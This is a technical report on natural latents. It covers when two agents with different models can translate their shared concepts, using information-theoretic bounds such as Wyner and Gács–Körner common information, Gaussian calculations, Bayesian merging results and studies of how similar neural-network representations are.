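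The constant avoids this because it mediates only approximately. Its mediation error of 9 × 10^−10 bits comes entirely from the copying hypothesis, and even an error that small lets it omit a million bits in a case Bob considers almost impossible. The smoke detectors in the building with rare fires had the same problem, but both agents there agreed that fires were rare, whereas here Alice thinks Bob's rare case is the normal one.

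### Latents that survive a change of weights

The August 2024 post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proved a theorem that bears on how Alice and Bob could find a latent like the matched string in general. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

The theorem considers several distributions over the same observables, a weighted mixture of them, and a latent that depends on the observables by the same rule under all of them. Suppose the latent is approximately natural under the mixture, and tiny changes to the weights don't change its errors. Then it is approximately natural under each component distribution, with errors no larger than the mixture's errors divided by that component's weight. Redundancy doesn't need the condition on the weights, because the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average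 of the components' errors.

A reader of the post offered an example from finance and was told that he had understood it correctly. A trading firm predicts share prices with a weighted average of several models. If some set of "market factors" is a natural latent for the average, and stays one when the firm shifts the weights, then every model in the average must take those factors into account. If one of the models just produced random prices, the factors would not remain a natural latent when the weights shifted.

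The theorem picks out the right latent when applied to the channel with copying and scrambling equally likely. The matched string has a redundancy error of 1 bit from each string. This is the maximum over all weights, so a tiny change in the weights leaves it the same. The theorem then bounds the errors at 2 bits under pure copying and under pure scrambling, and the actual errors are zero. In the same mixture, X1 and the constant both have errors of about half a million bits.

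The theorem doesn't help with Alice's own weights. Dividing the error of X1 by 2^−50 gives a bound of about a million bits under scrambling, which is roughly its actual error there. To benefit from the theorem, Alice and Bob must know which hypotheses they disagree about and give each one substantial weight. They can do this for the channel because there are only two hypotheses and both agents have considered them. Two trained models that differ slightly on thousands of tokens don't come with a list of the hypotheses they disagree about.

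### Program lengths instead of probabilities

Another repair drops probability distributions. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, and they have to agree on which drinks count as the same drink.

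The observables are now particular strings of data that both agents have seen, and the latents are strings too. One latent mediates if the latent, together with a separate string of details for each observable, is nearly the shortest description of all the observables. Another latent is redundant if, for each observable taken alone, the latent and some details are nearly its shortest description. The theorem says that a short program can compute the redundant latent from the mediating one. The program's length is at most of the order of

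ε + ε′ + log K(x),

where ε and ε′ are the errors in the two conditions, in bits, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces all the data.

Agents with different prior beliefs correspond to agents with different programming languages. The bits needed to simulate one language in the other are added to the error, so a 50-bit difference between priors increases the error by about 50 bits.

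This works because of the channel. Suppose both agents have seen two matching strings. Describing them by stating the string once and copying it takes about a million bits, while stating both separately takes two million. Bob's prejudice against copying adds 50 bits to the first description, which is still far shorter, so both agents put the string into the latent. If the strings don't match, copying is useless to both agents, and neither latent needs to contain a string.

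But the repair introduces a premise at least as demanding as the one it removes. When the authors mentioned this version as a way round the problem, one reader asked how it could be one, since both agents certainly observe the same data points. This is a good objection, because the theorem tolerates different priors on the basis that the agents share all the relevant data, and two learners with different training data do not. The post assumes that the customer and the bartender have both observed the same drinks and already divided them into individual instances, and it acknowledges that this is the "most egregious simplification" in the story.

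This version also concerns data the agents already have, whereas the probabilistic theorem concerns what they expect before they see X1 and X2. Alice and Bob still make opposite predictions about the strings until they see them. A reviewer also noted that the post contains no rigorous example or proof that such latents exist. He suggested feeding long random strings into one fixed program. With high probability, the program should be a natural latent for the outputs. Even if such latents exist, nobody can compute shortest descriptions in general, so the agents could only approximate them.

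### Letting the channel decide

Wentworth's third suggestion in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is to build the theory around one distribution, such as the environment's true distribution. If both agents' latents are approximately natural under that distribution, Theorem 1 applies directly, even if the agents' predictions disagree.

But neither agent can see the true distribution. If the channel copies, the real mediation error of Bob's constant is a million bits, while under his own model it is a billionth of a bit. He cannot discover the discrepancy before he sees the strings. The suggestion would therefore need a further premise about how accurate the agents' models are, and that premise would have to exclude Bob.

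An experiment is more practical, since the agents disagree about something both can observe. Suppose they compare the two strings one bit at a time. Each match doubles the odds in favour of copying. After 50 matches, Bob considers copying and scrambling equally likely, and after 80 he puts the probability of scrambling at about one in a billion. By then, the rest of X1 has a redundancy error of about 0.001 bits in his model, so Alice's latent has become natural for him too. If the channel scrambles, Alice will probably change her mind even sooner, because the first pair has a 50% chance of differing and a single difference rules out copying.

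So fewer than a hundred of the million pairs are enough to make the agents' latents converge. So few are needed because each agent gives the other's hypothesis some probability, however small, and every pair of bits tests it. If Bob had given copying zero probability, no number of matches would have changed his mind. And if the agents disagreed about what happens in a fire, they might have to wait years for the first useful observation.

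### Whether concepts should survive a small update

Several commenters on the post questioned whether the counterexample is a problem. One gave the example of a short paper reporting a clever experiment that decides between two theories of neural activity. The paper may contain far less information than a brain, but researchers who read it will change how they divide the brain into parts. This commenter saw no reason why the size of an update should be proportional to the size of the system it concerns. Another compared such cases to phase changes, where a small change in conditions has a large effect, though he would have been more comfortable if such cases were rare.

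This argument is convincing for the channel. Fifty bits of evidence can reverse odds of a quadrillion to one, and someone whose mind has changed that much may well need new concepts. But other discoveries change predictions without changing concepts. People made many new predictions about water after they learned that it is H2O, and they still meant the same thing by "water". Alice wants to know which kind of disagreement she has with Bob, and she can't tell from the size of the KL divergence.

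One suggestion from the same discussion was that the agents might be built to handle incompatible hypotheses as people usually do, by keeping a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and a probability for each set. Alice and Bob would then both have a latent for the copying channel and a latent for the scrambling channel, and they would differ only about which one to use. The matched string works in much the same way, since its blank value records that the strings don't match. But the theorems don't require agents to think like this, and an agent rewarded only for accurate predictions gains almost nothing by keeping a detailed latent for a hypothesis with a probability of one in a quadrillion.

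## Exact calculations of how good a shared latent can be

Even when Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables, the translation theorem helps them only if a good natural latent exists. If every latent that explains X1 and X2 has a large redundancy error, the theorem is still true, but Alice has no good latent to apply it to. The joint distribution of the observables determines how small the errors can be. A series of posts from June and July 2026 calculates the smallest possible errors for Gaussian (bell-curve) observables. Much of the work was recognising that information theorists had already solved the hard part under other names.

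### Two older measures of what variables share

Mutual information is the number of bits that X1 and X2 share, but there may be no variable that contains exactly those bits. Information theorists have looked for one in two ways.

In 1973, Gács and Körner asked for the most informative variable computable from either observable alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two systems that label whatever passes through an intersection. One system has the single label "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labels that can always be computed from either system's output alone are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". The entropy of this shared labelling is the *Gács–Körner common information*, G. In the terms of this report, G is the entropy of the largest redund, which is the block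 label when the observables have finitely many values.

Two years later, Wyner asked for the simplest variable that explains all the dependence. Here Karakasis and Saad's example is a pair of microphones recording one speaker. Neither recording reveals the voice exactly, because each contains its own noise, but given the voice the two recordings are independent. *Wyner's common information*, W, is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry:

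W = min I(Λ;X1,X2), over all latents with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

Wyner's paper opens with a pair of variables built like our running example, with one shared part and a private part each (the page is reproduced in Tan (2021), *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*). The entropy of the shared part is the obvious measure of what such a pair has in common, and Wyner wanted a measure for pairs that don't split this way. He also gave W a practical meaning, as about the number of common random bits per pair that two processors need to generate a good approximation to a long run of pairs when they can't communicate.

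Mutual information lies between the two measures:

G ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ W.

In the running example, all three are 1 bit. As Karakasis and Saad explain, G equals the mutual information exactly when the observables are independent given the largest redund. A redund that mediates is an exact natural latent and carries only I(X1;X2) bits, so W can't be larger than that. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when G equals W.

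### One per cent of noise

Suppose again that the copy of S in the second string is wrong one time in a hundred. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, quote Wyner's formula for two fair bits that differ with probability a, where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a:

W = 1 + h(a) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2a))/2).

The private digits A and B don't change W, because independent noise added to one observable never does. In bits, the three measures are:

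| How often the copy is wrong | G | I(X1;X2) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Adding 1% noise barely changes the mutual information but reduces G to zero, because G depends only on which pairs of strings are possible, and the noise makes every pair possible. So no exact natural latent remains, but the first digit of X1 is still a good approximate one, with redundancy errors of 0 and 0.08 bits.

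Information theorists have loosened G in much the same way. According to Karakasis and Saad, Salamatian and colleagues allow a function f(X1) that X2 determines only approximately, with H(f(X1)|X2) ≤ δ bits. This conditional entropy is the deterministic redundancy error of the latent f(X1), although Salamatian and colleagues were trying to compress data from separate sources.

### The sum rule

The series connects Wyner's measure to natural latents through an identity that holds for every latent and distribution. The identity uses the stochastic redundancy errors, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), and its derivation takes three steps.

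1. The information that both observables give about the latent is what X1 gives plus what X2 adds, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1).
2. The information that Λ and X2 together give about X1 can be split in either order: I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1) + I(X1;X2|Λ). Hence I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1) + I(X1;X2|Λ) − I(X1;X2).
3. Adding the two results cancels I(Λ;X1):

total redundancy error = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + mediation error.

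In the running example, the latent consisting of S and a bit for whether A equals B carries 2 bits about the strings. The strings share 1 bit and the mediation error is 1 bit, so the total redundancy error is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 bits, as in the earlier table.

If Alice requires exact mediation, the last term is zero and the total is smallest when the latent carries as little information as possible. The minimum is therefore W − I(X1;X2). With 1 per cent noise, this is 0.07 bits. The first digit of X1 has a total of 0.08 bits, so it is nearly the best exact mediator. The best one is a hidden fair bit copied into each string with an error rate of about half a per cent.

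The rule also completes the argument about exact natural latents. If W equals the mutual information, Wyner's latent has no redundancy error and is an exact stochastic natural latent. The block label is then an exact deterministic natural latent, so G also equals the mutual information.

If Alice instead requires zero redundancy error, her latent can carry information only about the block, which is at most G bits. Her mediation error is then at least I(X1;X2) − G. With 1 per cent noise, G is zero, so her mediation error is at least 0.92 bits, which is all of the mutual information between X1 and X2.

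### Two Gaussian readings

Suppose X1 and X2 are the readings of two equally accurate thermometers in the same room. They are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated readings and 1 for identical ones. G is zero for any ρ below 1. Witsenhausen showed that a variable computable from each reading alone would require a feature of X1 and a feature of X2 that are perfectly correlated, and no two features of these readings have a correlation above ρ. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) extends the result to any pair whose joint density is positive everywhere.

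Wyner's measure behaves quite differently. Scale the readings to have a variance of 1, and write them as

X1 = √ρ · Λ + √(1 − ρ) · N1 and X2 = √ρ · Λ + √(1 − ρ) · N2,

where Λ, N1 and N2 are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. Λ plays the part of the room's temperature and mediates exactly. *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Gaussian Sources* (2026) gives the same construction, with Λ scaled differently, as the one that achieves Wyner's minimum. The quantities in the sum rule are

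I(X1;X2) = ½ log2 [1/(1 − ρ²)] and W = ½ log2 [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

Subtracting the first from the second gives a total redundancy error of log2(1 + ρ). The two thermometers are alike, so each has half of it:

least redundancy error per reading = ½ log2(1 + ρ).

A different exact mediator could lower the error for one reading only by raising it for the other. The deterministic errors can't be smaller than the stochastic ones, so the same minimum applies to them.

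This error grows as the readings become more alike and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. An estimate of Λ from one accurate thermometer has some variance, and adding a second, equally accurate thermometer roughly halves it. Halving the variance of a Gaussian provides half a bit of information. With better thermometers the variance is smaller, but the second reading still roughly halves it.

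At ρ = 1 the error drops to zero, because the readings are identical and X1 itself can be the latent. The series concludes that a fully shared concept has the largest error when agreement is near-perfect. That is true in absolute bits, but the missing half bit concerns ever finer detail as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.999 the readings share 4.5 bits. One reading gives Λ to within about 0.03, and both together give it to within about 0.02. Alice would rarely care about this difference, and rounding discards this kind of detail.

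### Leaving some dependence unexplained

Alice can reduce the redundancy error by accepting a latent that explains less. Let α be the correlation that remains between the readings once the latent is known. It can be anything from 0, where the latent explains everything, to ρ, where it explains nothing. The mediation error is ½ log2 [1/(1 − α²)]. Sula and Gastpar found the least information a latent can carry for each such error:

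½ log2 [(1 + ρ)(1 − α)/((1 − ρ)(1 + α))].

Putting this into the sum rule cancels most of the factors and leaves

least redundancy error per reading = ½ log2 [(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)].

The first bit of shared information that Alice leaves unexplained reduces the redundancy error the most, even when the amount is small. At ρ = 0.8 the readings share 0.74 bits, and a latent that explains all of it has a redundancy error of 0.42 bits per reading. If Alice leaves 0.05 bits unexplained, the error drops to 0.26 bits.

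The two kinds of error are equal when α = ρ/(1 + ρ), and both are then

½ log2 [(1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)].

Every latent over these readings has at least one error this large. As ρ approaches 1, this lower bound approaches ½ log2(4/3), or 0.21 bits, which agrees with the "fifth of a bit" in the series. The author also ran a random search that found no latent below the curve, but Sula and Gastpar's proof is much stronger evidence because it covers every latent, Gaussian or not.

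Here are some values, in bits except for the first and last columns:

| ρ | I(X1;X2) | Redundancy error per reading with exact mediation | Balanced floor | Dependence explained at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 93% |

The floor is tiny at ρ = 0.1 only because the readings share so little, and the balanced latent leaves most of that unexplained. At ρ = 0.5, a latent that explains everything the readings share has a redundancy error for each reading that exceeds the total they share. The last column rises smoothly, without the sharp threshold that the series describes between readings that overlap enough to have a worthwhile shared concept and readings that don't. Any threshold therefore depends on how much error Alice will accept.

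### Many features at once

Sula and Gastpar also solved the case where X1 and X2 are lists of jointly Gaussian numbers. One can always transform the two lists into pairs of features, each with its own correlation and independent of the other pairs. For a given total mediation error, the best latent lowers the leftover correlation of every strongly correlated pair to the same level, which the series calls the waterline, and ignores any pair whose correlation is already below it.

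For example, suppose three pairs of features have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the waterline is 0.5. The latent describes the first two pairs and omits the third. Its mediation error is about 0.48 bits, and its redundancy error is about 0.30 bits for each observable.

The series predicts from this that, as correlations weaken with distance, shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of blurring, and suggests looking for the effect in neural networks. The formulas do imply that features drop out one at a time, but also that the latent's information about each one declines gradually first. As the waterline rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8, the latent's information about the second feature falls from 1.58 bits to 0.79 to zero.

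### Runs of flips and rolls

The half bit also appears outside the Gaussian case, in Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a coin or die with an unknown bias. Let X1 and X2 be two equally long runs of flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and let the latent be the exact bias. This latent mediates perfectly, and its stochastic redundancy error is the information the second run adds about the bias. That is 0.20 bits for single flips, 0.42 bits for runs of ten and almost exactly 0.50 bits for runs of a thousand.

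More flips don't remove the error, because however many Alice has seen, a second run of the same length doubles her sample and roughly halves the variance of her estimate. Each unknown quantity contributes half a bit in the limit. A six-sided die has five unknown probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others, so the redundancy error for its full set of biases tends to 2.5 bits per run.

This calculation covers only one particular latent and, unlike the Gaussian result, doesn't prove that no other exact mediator would do better. It also depends on the bias being continuous. For the coin that lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, by contrast, the redundancy error goes to zero as the runs get longer.

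### Who sees which observable

In the series, Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Alice sees only X1, Bob sees only X2, and the redundancy error is how much each could still learn about the latent from the other's camera. In Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, both agents model both observables, and the question is whether one agent's latent determines the other's.

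The Gács–Körner measure fits the camera set-up well. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) connects it to common knowledge, which Aumann defined as what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. In the paper's example, the world is in one of four states. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 4, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 2. If the true state is 2, both know that it is either 1 or 2. But this isn't common knowledge, because Bob thinks the state might be 1, in which case Alice would think it might be 4. For cameras with Gaussian noise, G is zero, so nothing informative about the feeds is common knowledge.

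The series then suggests that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ from ours by such a remainder. This follows for two observers who each have only one noisy view, but not for two agents who model both views. If Alice and Bob both model both thermometers and use the room's actual temperature as their latent, each latent determines the other exactly, whatever the correlation between the readings.

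The half bit does limit what Alice can guarantee about a Bob she knows nothing about. He might use X1 as his latent, and he would then lack exactly the information about her latent that X2 would add, which for Λ is ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits. A coarser latent, such as whether the room is warmer than usual, would be safer to translate but would explain less.

### Why discrete data can behave differently

The Gaussian formulas depend only on correlations, but correlation doesn't determine how good a natural latent can be. Compare two fair bits with two Gaussian readings that have the same correlation. The least redundancy errors per observable, under exact mediation and in bits, are:

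| Correlation | Two fair bits | Two Gaussian readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.499 |

As the observables become more alike, the error shrinks for the bits and grows for the readings. Once the noise is small enough, the second observable has no finer detail to add about a bit. Repetition also reduces the error. If each string contains five copies of S, and each copy is independently wrong one time in a hundred, either string determines S to within 0.0002 bits. The series includes the speculation that this advantage is part of why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

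Concepts such as words or kinds of object may be more like the bits than the thermometer readings, in which case we can learn little about them from the half bit. Data can also have blocks that are almost, but not fully, separate, as with the channel that almost certainly copies. The series acknowledges that Gaussian methods can't handle such cases.

The sum rule applies to text and images, and the least total redundancy error under exact mediation is still W − I(X1;X2). Calculating that error requires the value of W, but Sula and Gastpar note that explicit solutions exist for only a handful of special cases. They also note that the search for the best mediator is not a convex problem, so a numerical search can settle on a latent that is far from the best.

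## Which real learners meet the premises

The results so far assume finished models that meet the premises. Whether learning produces such models depends on the learner, and the evidence varies widely by premise.

### Ideal Bayesians with different priors

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two Bayesians with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, their predictions will merge, provided their priors meet one condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture that proves and simulates the theorem, shows that if Alice gives a positive probability to every event to which Bob gives one, Bob is certain that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future will shrink to zero. For Alice to be certain of this too, Bob must also give a positive probability to every event to which she gives one.

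The condition, called absolute continuity, is stronger than it sounds because it covers events that no finite amount of data can confirm or rule out. Suppose Alice is sure that a coin lands heads half the time, and Bob is sure that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Both think every finite sequence of flips is possible. But Bob gives probability 1 to the share of heads converging to 60 per cent, and Alice gives it probability 0, so the distance between their forecasts stays at 1 however many flips they see. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that merging essentially requires absolute continuity. A learner can meet the condition by considering many hypotheses. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian mixture that gives some weight to the true distribution merges with it, so two such learners also merge with each other.

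Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts out expecting heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent, though neither rules out any bias. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this coin, because both agents assign zero probability to a bias of exactly 65 per cent, but another theorem does.) After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their forecasts for the whole future are still 0.23 apart in total variation, down from 0.99 at the start. This distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so they would need about 340,000 flips to reduce it to 0.01.

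Six hundred flips are too few for translating latents. Over the next 2,000 flips, the distance between the two agents is about 0.20. The bound for agents who nearly agree then allows up to 0.92 bits of extra uncertainty about a two-valued latent, which can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty in total.

More flips also leave less dependence between batches for the latent to explain. For an agent that starts with every bias equally likely, two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information. After the first 600 flips, either agent has a good idea of the bias, and two further batches share only about 0.35 bits. After 340,000 flips, two further batches share a few millionths of a bit. By the time the agents agree closely, almost no dependence is left, because the bias is fixed and the data gradually reveal it. If every pair of batches came from a new coin, the agents could come to agree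 about how coins vary and would still need each coin's bias to explain the dependence between its two batches.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart slightly relaxed absolute continuity. Under their weaker condition, an agent must be certain that she and the other agent will either reach consensus or polarise, but she may give polarising a positive probability. They also give an example in which one piece of shared evidence turns agreement into disagreement. Alice gives an event G a probability of 0.1, and Bob gives it 0.9. They toss a fair coin that is independent of G. Let A be the event that G happens and the coin lands heads, or that neither happens. Both agents give A a probability of 0.5. After they see heads, Alice lowers her probability for A to 0.1 and Bob raises his to 0.9.

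To agree on observables, two agents must agree on their joint distribution as well as on each observable separately. Suppose X1 records whether A happens and X2 records how a coin lands. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and the same probabilities to X2. But Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that either A happens and the coin lands heads, or A doesn't happen and it lands tails. Bob puts that chance at 90 per cent, so they don't meet the premise.

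### How far apart trained networks are

Neural networks don't train on one endless stream of data, and their training doesn't follow Bayes' rule. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) notes that independently trained models will almost never make exactly the same predictions, even with the same training data.

Networks that perform equally well can make very different predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image network, ResNet18, more than once on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the resulting networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.13, or 1.6 bits per image. The test loss is the divergence of the true labels from the network's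 predictions, measured in the same units, so the two networks were about as far from each other as either was from the true labels. Both were unusually weak classifiers because the researchers had limited the last layer to two numbers so that they could plot it. Better networks should be closer to each other.

Most studies compare only the labels that networks choose. Two networks that are each wrong on 10 per cent of images could in principle disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of them. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes a 2022 finding by Jiang and colleagues that the disagreement rate is close to the error rate, so these two networks would disagree on about 10 per cent. The finding holds for new images of the kind the networks trained on, and it implies that disagreement disappears only as the error rate falls to zero.

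If both networks are nearly certain of their answers and disagree 10 per cent of the time, the total variation distance between them is about 0.1. For a latent with 1,000 possible values, which can hold up to 10 bits, the bound for nearly agreeing agents adds about 1.5 bits of error. Alice would still have a useful guarantee if the other errors were small.

However, two networks can choose the same label, such as "cat", when one gives it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent, and the premise concerns the probabilities. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) defines a measure of disagreement in labels, which counts each network's label as a vote, and one of disagreement in probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean. It then separates disagreement within a family of architectures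 from disagreement between families. This kind of comparison would help show whether a class of similar learners comes closer to meeting the premise than learners in general.

Disagreement matches error less reliably away from the training distribution. The match depends on calibration, which roughly means that answers the networks give a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration failed on both ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, and RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells. Agreement between networks still ranked their accuracy very well, with rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. So someone without labels can use disagreement to tell which networks are doing badly on unfamiliar data, but not to estimate their error rates.

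*Model Agreement via Anchoring* adds that, for many shifts in the data, agreement on the new distribution rises linearly with agreement on the old one. It also points out that these observations don't explain when separately trained networks will agree.

### When equal predictions fix a network's last layer

Agreement matters here because of what it implies about internal variables. For one broad family of networks, exactly equal predictions imply more than the natural latent theorems do. The family includes many image classifiers and the language models that predict one token at a time. Each network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), called the embedding, and has another list g(y), called the unembedding, for each possible label or next token y. Its predictions are

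P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the labels y′.

Suppose two such networks give the same probabilities for every x and y, and their embeddings have the same number of dimensions. Suppose also that at least one of the networks meets a condition called diversity, meaning that its embeddings, and the differences between its unembeddings, spread out over every dimension of the space. Then an earlier theorem, which both papers by Nielsen and colleagues restate, says that the embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map:

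f(x) = A f′(x), for some matrix A.

The hidden layers below the embedding can differ in number and design. The diversity condition requires more labels than dimensions, and language models with tens of thousands of tokens easily meet this requirement.

We can compare this result with the translation theorem by letting X1 be the input and X2 the label. The embedding is a function of the input, and it is an exact mediator because the prediction depends on the input only through f(x). But it can't be recovered from the label, since thousands of possible embeddings could produce the label "cat", so it is a poor redund and not a natural latent. It is translatable anyway, because that result covers only Bobs who build their predictions in this way, which excludes agents like Carol. This is a real case in which a narrower class of agents makes more of Alice's variables translatable than naturality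 would.

Networks that model how hidden factors generate images need different restrictions. If the factors combine in an arbitrary nonlinear way, the data can't identify them without further assumptions, as Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) note in *Mechanistic Independence*. They prove that several assumptions are sufficient. In the simplest, each factor controls its own set of pixels, no factor splits into smaller ones with the same property, and the learned model respects the same separation. The learned factors then match the true ones, apart from their order and a reversible recoding of each. Like the mediation premise, this assumption constrains the learner's model as well as the world.

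### When predictions are only close

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the linear result doesn't survive a small KL divergence. They construct two networks as follows.

1. The first network puts the embeddings of each class in a cluster that points towards the unembedding of that class.
2. The second network has the same clusters and unembeddings, but assigns them to the classes in a different order. In one network "truck" might lie between "automobile" and "ship", and in the other between "automobile" and "horse".
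3. Both networks then get longer and longer unembeddings. This makes them almost certain of the right label, so the neighbours of a cluster affect only tiny probabilities.

As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings never rose above 0.001. This measure of similarity is 1 if the two sets are linear functions of each other and close to 0 if they have no linear relation. The channel that copies or scrambles relies on a similar weakness of KL divergence.

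The CIFAR-10 networks showed the same kind of rearrangement, with "truck" between different neighbours and a correlation of 0.55. This result doesn't confirm the theorem, though, because the networks' predictions were far apart.

The constructed pair isn't a counterexample to the translation theorem either. Its embeddings are dissimilar only in the sense that no linear map links them. A nonlinear map can move each cluster of the first network to its place in the second, and the theorem allows any function. The theorem also correctly identifies what the two networks must share, which is the predicted label. When both networks are nearly certain, this label is a function of the input and almost a function of the observed label, and it accounts for nearly all the dependence between the input and the observed label. It is therefore a good natural latent, and both networks' embeddings determine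 it. The networks differ in how their clusters are arranged, which is not part of any natural latent.

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues found a better measure of closeness. A network's logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before it turns them into probabilities, shifted here so that they average zero over the labels. Let d² be the mean squared distance between two networks' logits. With m dimensions, the theorem is

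mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ),

where μ measures how much the first network's logits vary in the direction in which they vary least. Close logits therefore guarantee that the embeddings are nearly linear functions of each other, unless some dimension is hardly in use.

A small KL divergence can guarantee small d² only if no label ever has a probability below some minimum τ. The bound is then

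d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL divergence.

With k labels, τ can't exceed 1/k, so the factor is at least 8,500 for 100 labels and at least 23 million for 50,000 tokens. Real networks often give unlikely tokens probabilities far below 1/k, which makes the factor even larger. This dependence on τ is provably close to the best possible, so a better proof won't reduce the factor much.

They also tested the idea by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher and others the difference in logits. Averages for two of the data sets were:

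| Data | Student's training goal | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Correlation of embeddings with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 labels | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, 7 labels | Squared logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Squared logit difference | 0.493 | 0.540 | 0.76 |

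On a third data set, of bird images, the teachers also learned attributes such as the colour of the crest. The students that minimised KL divergence named the birds more accurately than their teachers did, but a linear classifier applied to their embeddings identified the attributes only slightly better than chance (3 per cent). The classifier's accuracy on the embeddings of one kind of student trained on logits was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher's.

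These experiments compare two ways of training without holding the KL divergence fixed. On the synthetic points and the birds, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. So the results are useful for distillation but are weaker evidence that two networks with equally close predictions can differ internally. A linear classifier's failure to find the crest colour also doesn't show that a nonlinear one would fail.

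Larger networks may develop more similar predictions and embeddings without special training. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, using up to twenty random initializations for each width from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks had more similar embeddings, and their predictions were closer under a distance designed for the purpose. This was a toy problem, and the CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for the paper's guarantee to apply.

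### Networks that mediate by construction

Mediation is easier to establish than agreement, because for some networks it follows from the wiring. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates at each step:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), and P(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t)) = G(h(t)).

Let X1 be everything up to time t, X2 everything after it, and the latent the state h(t). The network's prediction for the next symbol depends on the past only through h(t). The next state depends only on h(t) and the next symbol, so the same argument applies to every later step. Under the network's own model, past and future are therefore independent given h(t), and the mediation error is exactly zero. This holds even if the network is untrained or predicts badly.

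Such a network qualifies as Bob. If Alice has a variable that, in Bob's model, can be determined from either the past or the future of the sequence alone, then Bob's state must determine it. For example, each half of a document shows which language it is in, so the network's state at the halfway point must determine the language, to within the redundancy errors. The theorem doesn't establish how the state encodes it.

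This is a substantial claim because the state is too small to hold the whole past. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, storing a sequence of 10,000 tokens takes about 156,000 bits without compression and perhaps 40,000 with good compression. The state therefore has to leave out most of the details, and the theorem identifies something it must keep.

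In the running example, a recurrent network reads the digits S, A, S and B in turn. If its predictions are right, its state after two digits must contain S. The state may also contain A without making the predictions less accurate. But if the state can hold only one bit, that bit must be S or its opposite, which makes the state a natural latent. A tight memory limit can therefore push a mediator towards naturality, but only if a natural latent exists.

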